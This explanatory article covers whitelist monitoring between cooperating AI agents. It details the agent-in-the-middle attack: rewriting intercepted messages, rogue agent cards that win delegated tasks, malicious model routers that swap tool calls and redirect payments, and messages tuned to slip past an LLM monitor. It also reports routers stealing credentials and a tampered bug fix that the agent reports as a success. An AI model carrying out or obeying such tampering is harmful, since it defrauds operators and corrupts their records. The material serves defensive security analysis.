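# Whitelist monitoring of messages and tool calls between AI agents, and the agent-in-the-middle attack

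## What agents send each other, and what a whitelist is

Whitelist monitoring is a security measure for software in which several AI agents work together. A monitor outside the agents checks every message and every request to use a tool against a list of what the operator permits, and blocks anything not on the list. Engineers have used such lists since the 1960s to control what people and programs may do on shared computers. They began using them between AI agents only recently, partly because of the agent-in-the-middle attack, in which an adversary intercepts communication between agents and changes what one of them receives.

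### Agents and messages

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the tools available, observing the outcome, and repeating. The model only produces text. A surrounding program turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model as more text. When the model outputs a request for a payment, ordinary software has to make the payment, so the request can be checked first.

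A multi-agent system has two or more agents and at least one channel through which one affects another. The channel might be a structured request, a note in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write. A message is anything one agent sends another, whether free text or labelled fields such as an amount and a date.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system as a directed graph, where the agents are points and an arrow runs from each sender to each of its receivers. Each agent has two sets, the agents it can receive from and the agents it can send to. In the chain A1 → A2 → A3, A2 receives only from A1 and sends only to A3. Together, these pairs of sets make up the communication structure. The paper's definition leaves out tools for simplicity. Anyone who wants to monitor tool use can add each tool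 as a point, with an arrow in for the call and an arrow out for the result.

The graph records how the designer intended messages to flow, but a message can still take another route, or follow an intended route with the wrong content.

Systems of this kind were still uncommon in mid-2026, at least among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. Those companies ran many agents but had mostly not connected them to each other. The main exception was coding assistants, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems also had a router agent that passed each query to a specialist agent, usually in one step with no back-and-forth.

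### Tool calls, MCP and A2A

A tool call is an agent's request to run a named function with given arguments. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic proposed in November 2024 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, 2025). Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema that defines its arguments and their types. The model reads the descriptions and picks the tool. The release post for the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a complete call to a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters". According to the same post, the protocol's main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month.

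The July version also requires the caller to copy the tool's name into a header, so a gateway on the network can route or refuse the call without reading the body. The arguments stay in the body unless the tool's designer chooses to copy some of them into headers too. A gateway that reads only the standard headers can therefore detect a call to a payment tool, but not the amount or the recipient.

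Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Google published A2A in April 2025, and its maintainers finalised version 1.0 in March 2026. A2A defines four objects. An agent card gives an agent's name, abilities, address and authentication method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. An artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the delegating agent cannot see the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

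Tool calls are easier to monitor than A2A messages. A tool call has a name and typed arguments, which a few lines of code can compare with a whitelist. An A2A message can be a single paragraph of English, with no such fields to compare.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain that the program running the agent builds a single list, starting with the operator's instructions and the user's request. After every tool call, the program adds the result and sends the whole list back to the model. A web page the agent has just fetched is therefore in the same list as the operator's instructions. Developers can add warnings against obeying such pages, but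 the warnings are also text, and later text can override them. All four widely used open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way.

The problem is harder between agents, because one agent's message to another is often supposed to be an instruction. A payment agent that ignored every instruction from other agents would be useless, so its designer cannot adopt the rule "never obey text from outside". The designer needs to know whether the instruction came from the right agent and whether anyone changed it on the way.

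### The man in the middle

In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone relays the traffic between two parties who believe they are communicating directly, such as a bank and a customer using a café's wireless network. The attacker can copy, alter or withhold the traffic. Web browsers counter this with encryption and certificates, which let them verify that they have reached the bank's own server and that nobody has altered the data in transit.

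Agents often lack that protection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts tampering between agents, which targets a message's meaning, with tampering in older distributed systems, where research concentrates on protocol-level integrity. A malicious instruction can pass for a legitimate task because agents' messages typically carry no cryptographic proof of origin. Many systems also infer who is speaking from the conversation and role descriptions, so anyone who writes like the planning agent may well be mistaken for it.

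Kong et al. list adversaries in the middle among the significant threats to communication between agents. He et al. named the agent-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker uses its own language model to write the altered messages.

### Permit or forbid, stop or record

A whitelist, which many engineers now call an allowlist, lists what may pass, and the system refuses everything else. With a blocklist, the system refuses only what is listed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", a principle they credited to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

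They argue that refusing by default makes mistakes visible. If an administrator forgets an entry in a whitelist, the gap blocks something legitimate, and the person it blocks complains. A missing entry in a blocklist lets something harmful through, and the gap can stay open for a long time because nobody runs into it in normal use.

The argument also applies to agents, with a complication. A harmful instruction can be phrased in endless ways in English, so a blocklist of phrases will always have holes. But so can a harmless one, which means nobody can write a complete whitelist of phrases either. Whitelists suit things that come in a limited number of forms, such as sender names, tool names or account numbers. Even then, they block the unusual along with the malicious. For example, a whitelist of known suppliers would block a genuine first invoice from a new supplier.

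When a check happens matters as much as the kind of list. An in-line check must finish before the message reaches its receiver or the tool runs. Logging records messages and tool calls without stopping them, so that someone can read the record later. Saltzer and Schroeder called this second approach "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where a thief can get in but the owner will see the damage. This helps when an owner who knows about a loss can limit it, as when an army learns that the enemy has its plan and draws up another. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on compromise recording, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record.

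An accurate log of a bank transfer may help to find a thief, but only after the money has left. For tool calls, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that developers both log tool use for audit and ask users to confirm sensitive operations. Unlike a log, an in-line check delays every message, and if it breaks down while refusal is the default, work stops.

### What a monitor has to be

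The standard test for a monitor comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that file or device, such as read or write, and if the cell is empty, the monitor refuses every request.

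Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism:

- It must check every request, with no way round it.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The study applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even when acting for a user, so the check did not cover every request. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

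Saltzer and Schroeder explained why the amount of code matters so much. A programming error that opens an unwanted path does not show up in everyday use, because honest users do not look for one. Somebody has to find the error by inspecting the code line by line, which is possible only if there is little code.

Pirch and colleagues apply the scheme to agents by treating the language model as the untrusted user, the program that runs it as the core of the operating system, and tools as the privileged functions that the core guards. Under this mapping, a rule written into the model's own instructions is not a monitor, because the untrusted model would be enforcing it on itself. A second language model that watches the first fails the requirement for complete testing.

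The classical scheme depends on knowing who sent each request, which a man in the middle can falsify. Anderson stated that the reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of every user and proper protection of the communications between users and the system, and left both to other techniques. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wrote that checking every request implies a foolproof way of identifying its source. Without one, a monitor that works perfectly can still approve a forged request, because it checks only whether the access matrix permits the request for the claimed sender. Anderson described a similar problem in the computer networks of 1972, where machines accepted each other's communications as valid on a "questionable basis", and warned that a hostile user who gained control of one machine might compromise the entire network.

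### Invoice 1042

A hypothetical small company pays its bills with three agents. The reader extracts the details from incoming invoices, the planner approves them, and the payer calls a payment tool. Invoice 1042 is for 4,800 euros, payable to account A, but an attacker wants the money to go to account B.

| From | To | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Planner | Invoice 1042, 4,800 euros, account A |
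| Planner | Payer | Approval to pay 4,800 euros to account A for invoice 1042 |
| Payer | Payment tool | A call with the amount 4,800 and account A |

The example is invented, but Reid and colleagues found companies already using agents to turn submitted documents into structured information. They also recommend applying the separation of duties to agents. This is an old rule from human organisations under which nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. The company in the example follows it, so a corrupted reader cannot pay anyone by itself.

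Separation of duties protects much less against an attacker who sits between the agents, because the planner can approve only what reaches it. If the attacker changes the account in the reader's message to B, the planner may approve a payment to B, and the payer will then make a correctly formed call. Every agent will have kept to its role. The attacker could also leave the fields alone and add a sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks, forge an approval from the planner, or resend an old, genuine one. Some of these changes would look odd to a simple program, but others would produce a message that looks like the agents' ordinary ones. Which of them could a list of permitted messages and calls catch?

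## How an attacker gets between agents and changes what they read

Whether a whitelist would catch the changed account on invoice 1042 depends partly on the attacker's position. An attacker who controls the network between the reader and the planner can rewrite the reader's message in transit. An attacker can also get the system to send its work to an agent they run, or control a service that already carries the company's traffic. The position determines which messages the attacker sees, which ones they can change, and whether encryption hinders them.

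### Controlling one agent's incoming messages

He et al. assume an attacker who can read and change only the messages sent to one agent, the victim. The attacker has no access to the victim's instructions or model, the other agents, the messages those agents send each other, or any outside tools or databases. The attacker knows what task the system is working on, but not which agents talk to each other or which models they run.

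The paper writes the agents as A₁ to Aₙ, and the sets of permitted senders and receivers for agent Aᵢ as Aᵢʳ and Aᵢˢ. The attacker's own agent, Aᵃᵈ, stands outside the system. At exchange number t it intercepts Mᵗ, the messages that the agents in the victim's receiving set have just sent. It has a goal, G, and it writes an instruction, Iᵗ, by this rule:

Iᵗ = Aᵃᵈ(Iᵗ⁻¹, Mᵗ, G)

The superscript t counts exchanges and is not an exponent. The attacker's language model uses its previous instruction, the newly intercepted messages and the goal to write the next instruction for the victim.

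The paper illustrates a round with a biology question put to a group of agents. The attacker's goal is that no question gets answered.

1. A₁ works on the question and sends its analysis to A₂, the victim. It has correctly reasoned that the energy electrons give up goes into making ATP, the molecule that powers cells.
2. The attacker's agent intercepts this analysis.
3. It reviews its last attempt by comparing its previous instruction with the new messages and judging how far the system has moved toward the goal. In the first round it has nothing to review.
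4. It writes a new instruction that fits both the conversation and the victim's role. Here it warns that the question is risky and that the victim should not help.
5. The victim reads the instruction and writes its own reply to the agents it normally sends to.
6. At the next exchange the attacker's agent intercepts again and repeats the review.

Step 5 matters most when designing a monitor. The victim itself sends the reply that spreads the damage, over a permitted route, so a check on the sender's name would not catch it.

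He et al. compare the review in step 3 to an optimiser that uses the intercepted messages as its reward signal. The attacker gets this signal only if the victim's behaviour affects messages the victim later receives. This happens in a debate, because the other agents answer the victim and the attacker reads their answers first. In a one-way chain, nothing A₃ writes returns to A₂, so the attacker learns little about whether the last instruction worked.

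The victim agent's role also limits what the attacker can do. An agent that only analyses what users want cannot insert code into the finished program, so the attacker has to make it write something that leads a later agent to insert the code.

The rule above produces an instruction rather than a lightly edited copy of the original message, so the attack relies on persuasion. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that He and colleagues wrote a template by hand for each task, and criticise the attack because a monitor can easily spot such obvious persuasion. Their own attacker controls some of the links between agents but cannot change the agents themselves. It replaces a message m with an altered version m′ and can keep doing so over many rounds.

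Yan and colleagues also build a monitor into the problem. It is a language model that reads every message and asks whether it fits the sender, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether it contains anything malicious. If Φ is a score for how well the system does its task, the attacker tries to

maximise Φ(without tampering) − Φ(with tampering), subject to f(m′) = 0 for every altered message,

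where f is 1 if the monitor flags the message and 0 if it does not. The same problem faces anyone writing a whitelist, since the attacker will look for the most harmful message that the list still permits. If the list accepts payments to any known supplier, for instance, the attacker can redirect invoice 1042 to the wrong known supplier.

Neither definition explains how the attacker gets onto the link. He and colleagues refer to established eavesdropping techniques and have in mind agents on different servers. But Yan and colleagues note that AutoGen and MetaGPT, two popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, mostly run in ordinary code environments, where agents communicate through function calls or between local processes. He and colleagues tested their attack on both frameworks, so their experiments measure what happens once an attacker controls the messages, not how hard it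 is to get that control.

### Being chosen through an agent card

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, written by a security tester on the company's SpiderLabs team, uses the same name for a different attack, which exploits the way agents find each other under A2A. A host agent takes the user's request, reads the cards of the available agents, and hands the task to whichever looks most suitable. An attacker who has broken into one agent, perhaps through a flaw in its operating system, would normally see only the tasks sent to that agent. But each agent supplies its own card, so the attacker exaggerates the agent's abilities there to try to attract the other agents' tasks as well.

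The tester set up a host and four agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was a rogue agent whose card claimed that it did everything well and should always have priority. The tester then asked for the value of one pound in dollars. The host's model wrote in its reasoning that the currency converter was directly relevant, but it chose the rogue agent because of that agent's supposed versatility and priority.

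This was a single demonstration, with all four agents on the tester's own machine. The agents were dummies with hard-coded replies, so nobody converted any currency or captured any real data. The post shows that the trick can work, but it doesn't measure how often it would work against a production system.

The rogue card also contained what was effectively an order, which a filter might catch. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tried subtler changes in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. They duplicated the card of an air-ticketing agent, altered one feature at a time, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to pick an agent for 106 generated booking requests.

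- When one name was three times as long but meant the same thing, the models picked the shorter name 96.7% of the time.
- When one card repeated the same description three times, they picked it 89.6% of the time on average.
- Given one positive and one negative description of similar length, they picked the positive one about 98% of the time.
- Given two descriptions closer in tone, they still picked the more positive one 84% of the time on average.

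Few honest providers would describe their own agent negatively, so the 84% is a better guide than the 98% to a real contest between two flattering cards. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may well choose differently. Still, the winning changes contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would not catch them.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) distinguish two kinds of attacker who could publish such a card. A malicious provider registers a web domain and puts up a deceptive card from the start, which is cheap and requires no break-in. The other kind of attacker breaks into a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its card. They consider the break-in more severe because it defeats any whitelisting or manual vetting of the provider, which stays on the list even though the attacker now writes its card.

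Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for a card. Several of them, including the name, description and skills, hold free text that the host passes to its model. A2A leaves open how a host finds cards. Their addresses can come from a standard location on a provider's site, a curated registry, or manual configuration. A host that chooses among unknown agents is therefore much more exposed than one whose developer entered a few addresses by hand. Few agents are publicly open to strangers so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. Signing cards helps against forgery, but, as the researchers point out, a correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

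Tools have the same weakness. According to *MalTool* (2026), attackers give malicious tools names and descriptions that make them look useful, so that users install them and agents call them.

Strictly speaking, a rogue agent that answers the host itself is an impostor, not a man in the middle. It becomes a man in the middle if it passes the task to the genuine agent and alters the answer before returning it. The host may not be able to tell the difference, since in both cases it receives a plausible result from the agent it selected.

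### Services that have to read the traffic

Many agents reach their language model through a router, a service that offers access to many model providers through one address and handles keys, billing and failures. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the agent's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. Between the two sessions, the router holds everything as readable text, including prompts, credentials and the tool calls the model requests.

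The operator of a router can read traffic that a network attacker could see only by breaking the encryption, forging a certificate or hijacking a route. Users let the router read their traffic so that it can forward it, and *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an authorised relay. Encrypting each connection does not help, because the router is a legitimate endpoint of both. Users never agreed to let the router change the contents, but nothing in the usual arrangement stops it from doing so.

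Luo and colleagues write a model's response as r = (x, c), where x is the text people read and c is the structured part the agent acts on, such as a tool call. The agent runs exec(c) without checking that the model produced c, so a malicious router can substitute any c′ that has the form the tool expects. The attack succeeds if exec(c′) differs from exec(c) while everything the developer can inspect afterwards looks much the same. For the payment agent, c is a call to pay 4,800 euros to account A, and c′ is the same call with account B.

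This attacker does not need to persuade the model. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that the agent can carry out the wrong action even when the model behaves perfectly.

A router sits between an agent and its model, but it can also change the messages agents send each other. Suppose the planner's model approves account A and the router changes the approval to account B. The planner's software then sends the altered approval to the payer under the planner's name. If every agent in the company uses the same router, whoever controls it can alter messages from all of them, which is far more than He and colleagues allow their attacker to do.

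Some routers already misbehave. For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed to it. These were cheap and free services, so a company can't infer much from the proportions about a gateway from an established vendor. The count of nine routers injecting code could also be too low, because two routers used triggers to avoid detection. As Xie and colleagues note, someone who tests such a router with a limited number of requests may see only good behaviour.

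An honest operator can also lose control of its software. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026 someone released malicious versions of the widely used open-source router LiteLLM that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys to see what would pass through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 sessions, the agent was running in an autonomous mode, where an altered command would probably run before anyone looked at it.

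It is less clear how many agents use such routers. Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. A custom connection to a model made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted the user's own credentials or a compatible address. These figures measure how many applications allow a router in the middle, but not how many users have put an untrustworthy one there.

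Tool servers have narrower access. A server has to read the arguments of each call it receives, and it writes the result that goes back to the agent. A malicious server can return a false result without interfering with any other traffic.

An attacker can also control everything an agent sees of the web. In *ClawTrap*, Zhao and Cui (2026) sent all the web traffic of OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent, through a machine that could rewrite it. In one demonstration, they asked the agent for the contents of the BBC's site and returned a forged page. GPT-5-mini summarised the fake headlines as news. GPT-5.4 replied that this was not the normal BBC homepage, said the traffic might have been intercepted, and suggested checking the BBC's news feed. In the other demonstration, they placed a fake warning over the real Google page. GPT-5.4 and two other models flagged it, while the smaller GPT-5-nano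 mostly described the page's structure.

These were two qualitative cases, and the researchers switched on the diversion from inside the agent's machine, using administrator rights that an outside attacker would first have to obtain. The stronger models' success may also not carry over to messages between agents. Those models can recognise a strange BBC front page because they have seen a great deal about the BBC. The planner has no background knowledge about a supplier's bank account, so account B looks as plausible as account A.

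### What each position depends on

A developer can try to keep out a man in the middle by running all the agents in one process (a single running program) or by protecting every connection with authenticated encryption, as web browsers do when they connect to a bank. Whether either defense works depends on the attacker's position.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker needs | All agents in one process | Authenticated encryption on every connection |
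|---|---|---|---|
| On the channel | Access to a link that carries the victim's incoming messages | Fails, as there is no network link to tap | Fails, unless the attacker has the keys or controls one end |
| Chosen through a card | A host that selects agents by reading cards, one of which the attacker writes | Usually fails, as the developer has already decided which agents take part | Works, as the host opens a secure connection to the attacker's agent |
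| Trusted intermediary | Control of a service that the operator allows to read the traffic | Works if the agents reach a model or tool through that service | Works, as the secure connection ends at the intermediary |

A system can move from a single process to a network without anyone rewriting its agents. AutoGen offers a standalone mode, in which all agents run in the same process, and a distributed mode. According to Microsoft's *Agent Runtime Environments*, part of the framework's documentation, developers can switch between the modes without changing how they implement their agents, because both use the same programming interface. A team can therefore put its agents' messages on a network for the first time while running the same agent code it last reviewed for security.

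The distributed mode also uses an intermediary. Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* labels this mode experimental and describes a host service that stays connected to every worker program and delivers the messages between them. Encrypting the connection to each worker would keep outsiders from reading the messages, but it would not protect them from an attacker who had taken over the host service unless the agents also protected each message end to end.

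End-to-end encryption is harder to apply to a model router because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the router needs to read some fields of a request to forward it. They propose that the provider sign only the part of the response that the agent will act on, so the router can still read everything but cannot change that part unnoticed.

### Attacks that look similar

Prompt injection through documents requires much less access than intercepting messages. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who alters a document in an agent's knowledge base and waits for the agent to process it. This attacker never sees the agents' messages, so cannot adjust the wording during a conversation as He and colleagues' attacker can.

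The two attacks overlap, because the instruction that He and colleagues' attacker sends is itself a prompt injection, delivered through a message instead of a document. But an attacker in the middle can also work without injection, for example by changing one account number to another. The paying agent correctly treats the number as data and pays the wrong account. Training a model to ignore stray instructions would not prevent this, because the changed number gives it no instruction to follow.

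An attacker compromises an agent by changing its instructions, model or software. He et al. argue that a defender can find such an agent by checking the profiles of the agents in the system, whereas interception leaves every agent as its developer made it. A monitor could also compare the sender's and receiver's copies of a message. The copies match if a compromised agent sent the false message itself, but differ if someone altered the message on the way, which signatures are designed to reveal. This comparison doesn't detect a malicious model router, because the router alters the content before an intact agent sends it, so the copies match even though the message is false.

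LevelBlue's attack belongs under both headings because it starts with a compromised agent and then uses the card to attract traffic the agent would not otherwise receive.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's simplest goal is refusal of service. He et al. tried to make whole systems decline to answer. In the invoice company, the equivalent would be a planner that never approves anything. LevelBlue's rogue agent could have a similar effect by returning meaningless errors, which the attacker hopes will annoy users without making them suspect an attack.

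An attacker may also try to plant a specific behaviour. On programming tasks, He and colleagues tried to get the agents to add a function that lists the files and folders in the computer's user directory. The finished program could still do its job, which probably made the other agents more likely to accept the addition. On multiple-choice questions, they tried to shift the answer by four letters, for example from B to F, which is much easier to notice. Luo and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a router adds a security hole to a correct bug fix. The public tests still pass because they check only whether the program works, and the agent reports success.

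An attacker may also want the system to deliver a false result that somebody will act on. In LevelBlue's example, the rogue agent could report that a pound is worth 100 dollars, which anyone would question, or change the true exchange rate very slightly, which could go unnoticed while other software uses it. The redirected payment on invoice 1042 is also a false result of this kind, with every field in the right format and only one wrong value.

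An attacker may be able to steal data without changing any messages. A router can copy credentials as they pass through it, and a rogue agent receives the user's data with each task it wins. If the attacker only reads, every message arrives as its sender wrote it and every tool call is genuine, so an in-line check of their contents gives no reason to block them. The theft may first become detectable when the attacker uses a stolen password, possibly on a system that the monitor does not cover.

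## How often the attack succeeded in tests

In the main tests by He and colleagues, the agent-in-the-middle attack succeeded in 40.7% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal, the task and the communication structure. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's goal appeared in the system's final output. The attacker tried to make the system either behave in a chosen way or refuse to answer. The tests did not include attempts to steal data or redirect a payment, so they are only indirect evidence about a case like invoice 1042.

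### The main results

He and colleagues built their systems with AutoGen and with Camel, a framework in which agents talk to each other in the roles of user and assistant. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, including the attacker's. The systems answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and wrote short programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used four communication structures:

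- Chain: only the first of three agents received the question. Each agent passed its analysis to the next, and the third gave the answer.
- Tree: two parent agents had two children each. Children of the same parent discussed the question and sent up a summary, and then the parents discussed it and answered.
- Complete: three agents debated, each hearing all the others, and a separate model acting as judge drew the answer from their messages.
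- Random: four agents debated, with new links and a new speaking order for each question, and a judge again decided.

The attacker controlled the messages reaching one victim agent. This was a child in the tree and the second agent in the other structures. With AutoGen, the attack succeeded in these percentages of cases:

| Attacker's goal | Task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
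| Wrong answer | Biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Wrong answer | Physics | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| Planted code | HumanEval | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Planted code | MBPP | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Refusal | Biology | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refusal | Physics | 90.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 70.8 |
| Refusal | HumanEval | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Refusal | MBPP | 85.9 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 65.8 |

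With Camel, wrong answers succeeded in 48.7% to 81.7% of cases, planted code in 73.1% to 98.5%, and refusals in 63.8% to 99.3%.

The chain was the most vulnerable to wrong answers in both frameworks because the second and third agents never received the question directly, so everything the third agent knew had passed through the victim. In the tree, the attacker lost control once the child's summary reached the parent, because it could not interfere with the parents' discussion.

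Some of the tree's resistance may come from its size rather than its structure, though. The tree had six agents and the chain had three, so a single victim made up a much smaller part of the tree.

Some figures also differ between the paper's tables. For wrong biology answers with Camel, the main table lists 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete structure, while two later tables reverse them. Several HumanEval figures differ by 2.5 to 13.4 points. Large differences between results, such as 93.1% versus 40.7%, are probably real, but small ones are weak evidence.

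### Why debate helps against wrong answers but not refusals

In the complete structure with AutoGen, the attacker made the system give a wrong biology answer in 43.9% of cases and refuse to answer in 94.9%. He et al. explain that in a debate the other agents can notice and challenge changes to a correct answer, whereas a refusal is simple to carry out and easy to argue for.

Another likely reason is that an agent that has worked out the answer to a biology question can check the victim's proposed answer against its own, but can't as easily disprove a warning that the question is too risky to answer. Developers also train models to be cautious about risky requests.

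Planted code also got through debates in 96.3% of HumanEval cases with AutoGen. The program still worked, so the other agents had no failed result to cite against it. Debate seems to help when a change contradicts something the other agents can work out for themselves, but they cannot work out a supplier's account number.

The wrong answers were also unusually easy to spot, because the questions had only four options, A to D, and the four-letter shift always gave a letter from E to H. A few lines of code that accepted only A to D would have blocked all of these attacks, in every structure. The 93.1% figure therefore shows how readily agents in a chain pass on an answer that cannot be right. It is poor evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by changing B to C, because the same code would accept C.

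### The victim's position and the attacker's persuasiveness

Agents in the complete structure spoke in a fixed order. When He and colleagues moved the attack from the second speaker to the third, the success rate for wrong biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% with AutoGen and from 48.7% to 97.2% with Camel. The other agents have less chance to object to the last speaker before the judge decides.

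Attacks also succeeded more often against agents higher in the tree. Attacking a parent instead of a child raised the success rate from 40.7% to 67.4% with AutoGen and from 68.2% to 96.5% with Camel. The rate for attacks meant to cause refusals changed much less, since it was already above 90% on these questions.

A designer who can't check every message equally should therefore start with the ones closest to the final decision. In the invoice company, that is the planner's approval to the payer. *MESA* (2026) gives a procedure for finding which links in a particular system do the most damage when intercepted. It runs each task once normally, then again with the messages on one link replaced by plausible but false information, and repeats this for every link.

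He et al. also wrote the attacker's instructions at three levels of persuasiveness, varying the role it claimed, the evidence it offered and how firmly it insisted. The most persuasive attacker claimed a manager's authority and presented its demand as a mandatory new rule. The rates below show how often the attack produced wrong biology answers with AutoGen.

| Persuasiveness | Tree | Complete |
|---|---|---|
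| Weakest | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Middle | 27.1% | 30.3% |
| Strongest | 40.7% | 43.9% |

All the main results come from attacks at the strongest level, so they reflect a fairly skilled attacker. Causing refusals took less skill, and even the weakest version caused a refusal in at least 70.6% of biology cases.

The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker used a stronger model, and less often when the victim's system did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's text attributes the 43.9% figure to a GPT-3.5 attacker, while its main table lists it for the default GPT-4o attacker.

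### MetaGPT and ChatDev

The most important result for whitelists comes from two existing systems that write software, MetaGPT and ChatDev. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester working in a fixed order, much like a chain. ChatDev has similar roles but divides the work into phases, each with a defined goal and output. Two agents discuss freely within a phase, but only on its topic. In the demand analysis phase, for example, they may discuss only what form the product should take.

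He et al. tried to plant the same file-listing function in both systems, intercepting messages to one role at a time. They excluded MetaGPT's tester because it cannot change the code.

| System | Victim agent | SoftwareDev | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Product manager | 100% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 100% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 100% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
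| MetaGPT | Engineer | 100% | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| ChatDev | Chief product officer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatDev | Chief executive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatDev | Chief technology officer | 45.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 63.6% | 60.1% | 69.3% |

SoftwareDev is a set of larger programming tasks that came with MetaGPT. He et al. used only its public problems, probably eleven of them, since 45.4% and 63.6% correspond to five and seven out of eleven. The 100% figures therefore come from very few cases.

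He et al. attribute the zero success rates in ChatDev to its fixed goals and outputs. The two executives' distance from the code seems unlikely to be the reason, because MetaGPT's product manager doesn't write code either, and an instruction planted with that agent reached the finished program at least 90.4% of the time. An early ChatDev phase that is allowed to pass on only the form of the product presumably leaves no room for a request about code. A whitelist of message types would impose a similar restriction.

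It still wasn't a controlled test of a whitelist, because He and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the restrictions removed from ChatDev or added to MetaGPT. The two systems also differ in other ways, including ChatDev's paired discussions and its reviewer, any of which may have helped ChatDev resist the attack. The results also don't separate the restrictions that ChatDev's software enforces from those its agents merely follow as instructions. That difference matters because a whitelist has to work even when the agents have been fooled.

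The early phases also looked secure because the attacker's goal was to plant a function, which is out of place in a discussion about the product's form. An attacker who wanted ChatDev to build the wrong kind of product could have argued for another permitted form, but nobody tested this.

The same limitation is clearer in the technical roles. The coding phase also had a fixed goal and output, but the planted function is code, which that phase is allowed to produce. The attack succeeded there in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases. He et al. suggest strict formats as a possible defence, but note that they would not suit free debate in areas such as scientific research.

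### No monitor and older models

None of these systems authenticated messages or had a monitor checking them in line, so the success rates do not estimate how often an attack on a well-protected company would work.

The models tested are also old. He et al. published in July 2025 but used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Later researchers have rerun versions of the attack, mostly on other models from 2024.

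Yan and colleagues used both versions as baselines for their own attack, on agents running Llama-3.1-70B, and averaged the results over the three levels of persuasiveness. Planted behaviours succeeded in 47.6% to 81.8% of cases and refusals in 62.2% to 84.6%. For planted answers in biology, the rate was 71.5% in a chain, 57.8% in a group where everyone debated, and 47.6% in a hierarchy. The order was the same in the original AutoGen tests, which a separate team ran, and this makes it more likely that chains really are easier to attack.

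Their own attack, which makes subtler changes over several rounds, succeeded in 63.1% to 86.3% of cases against agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. These rates are only loosely comparable with those of the original attack, because their attacker chose its own goal for each task and could pick an easier one.

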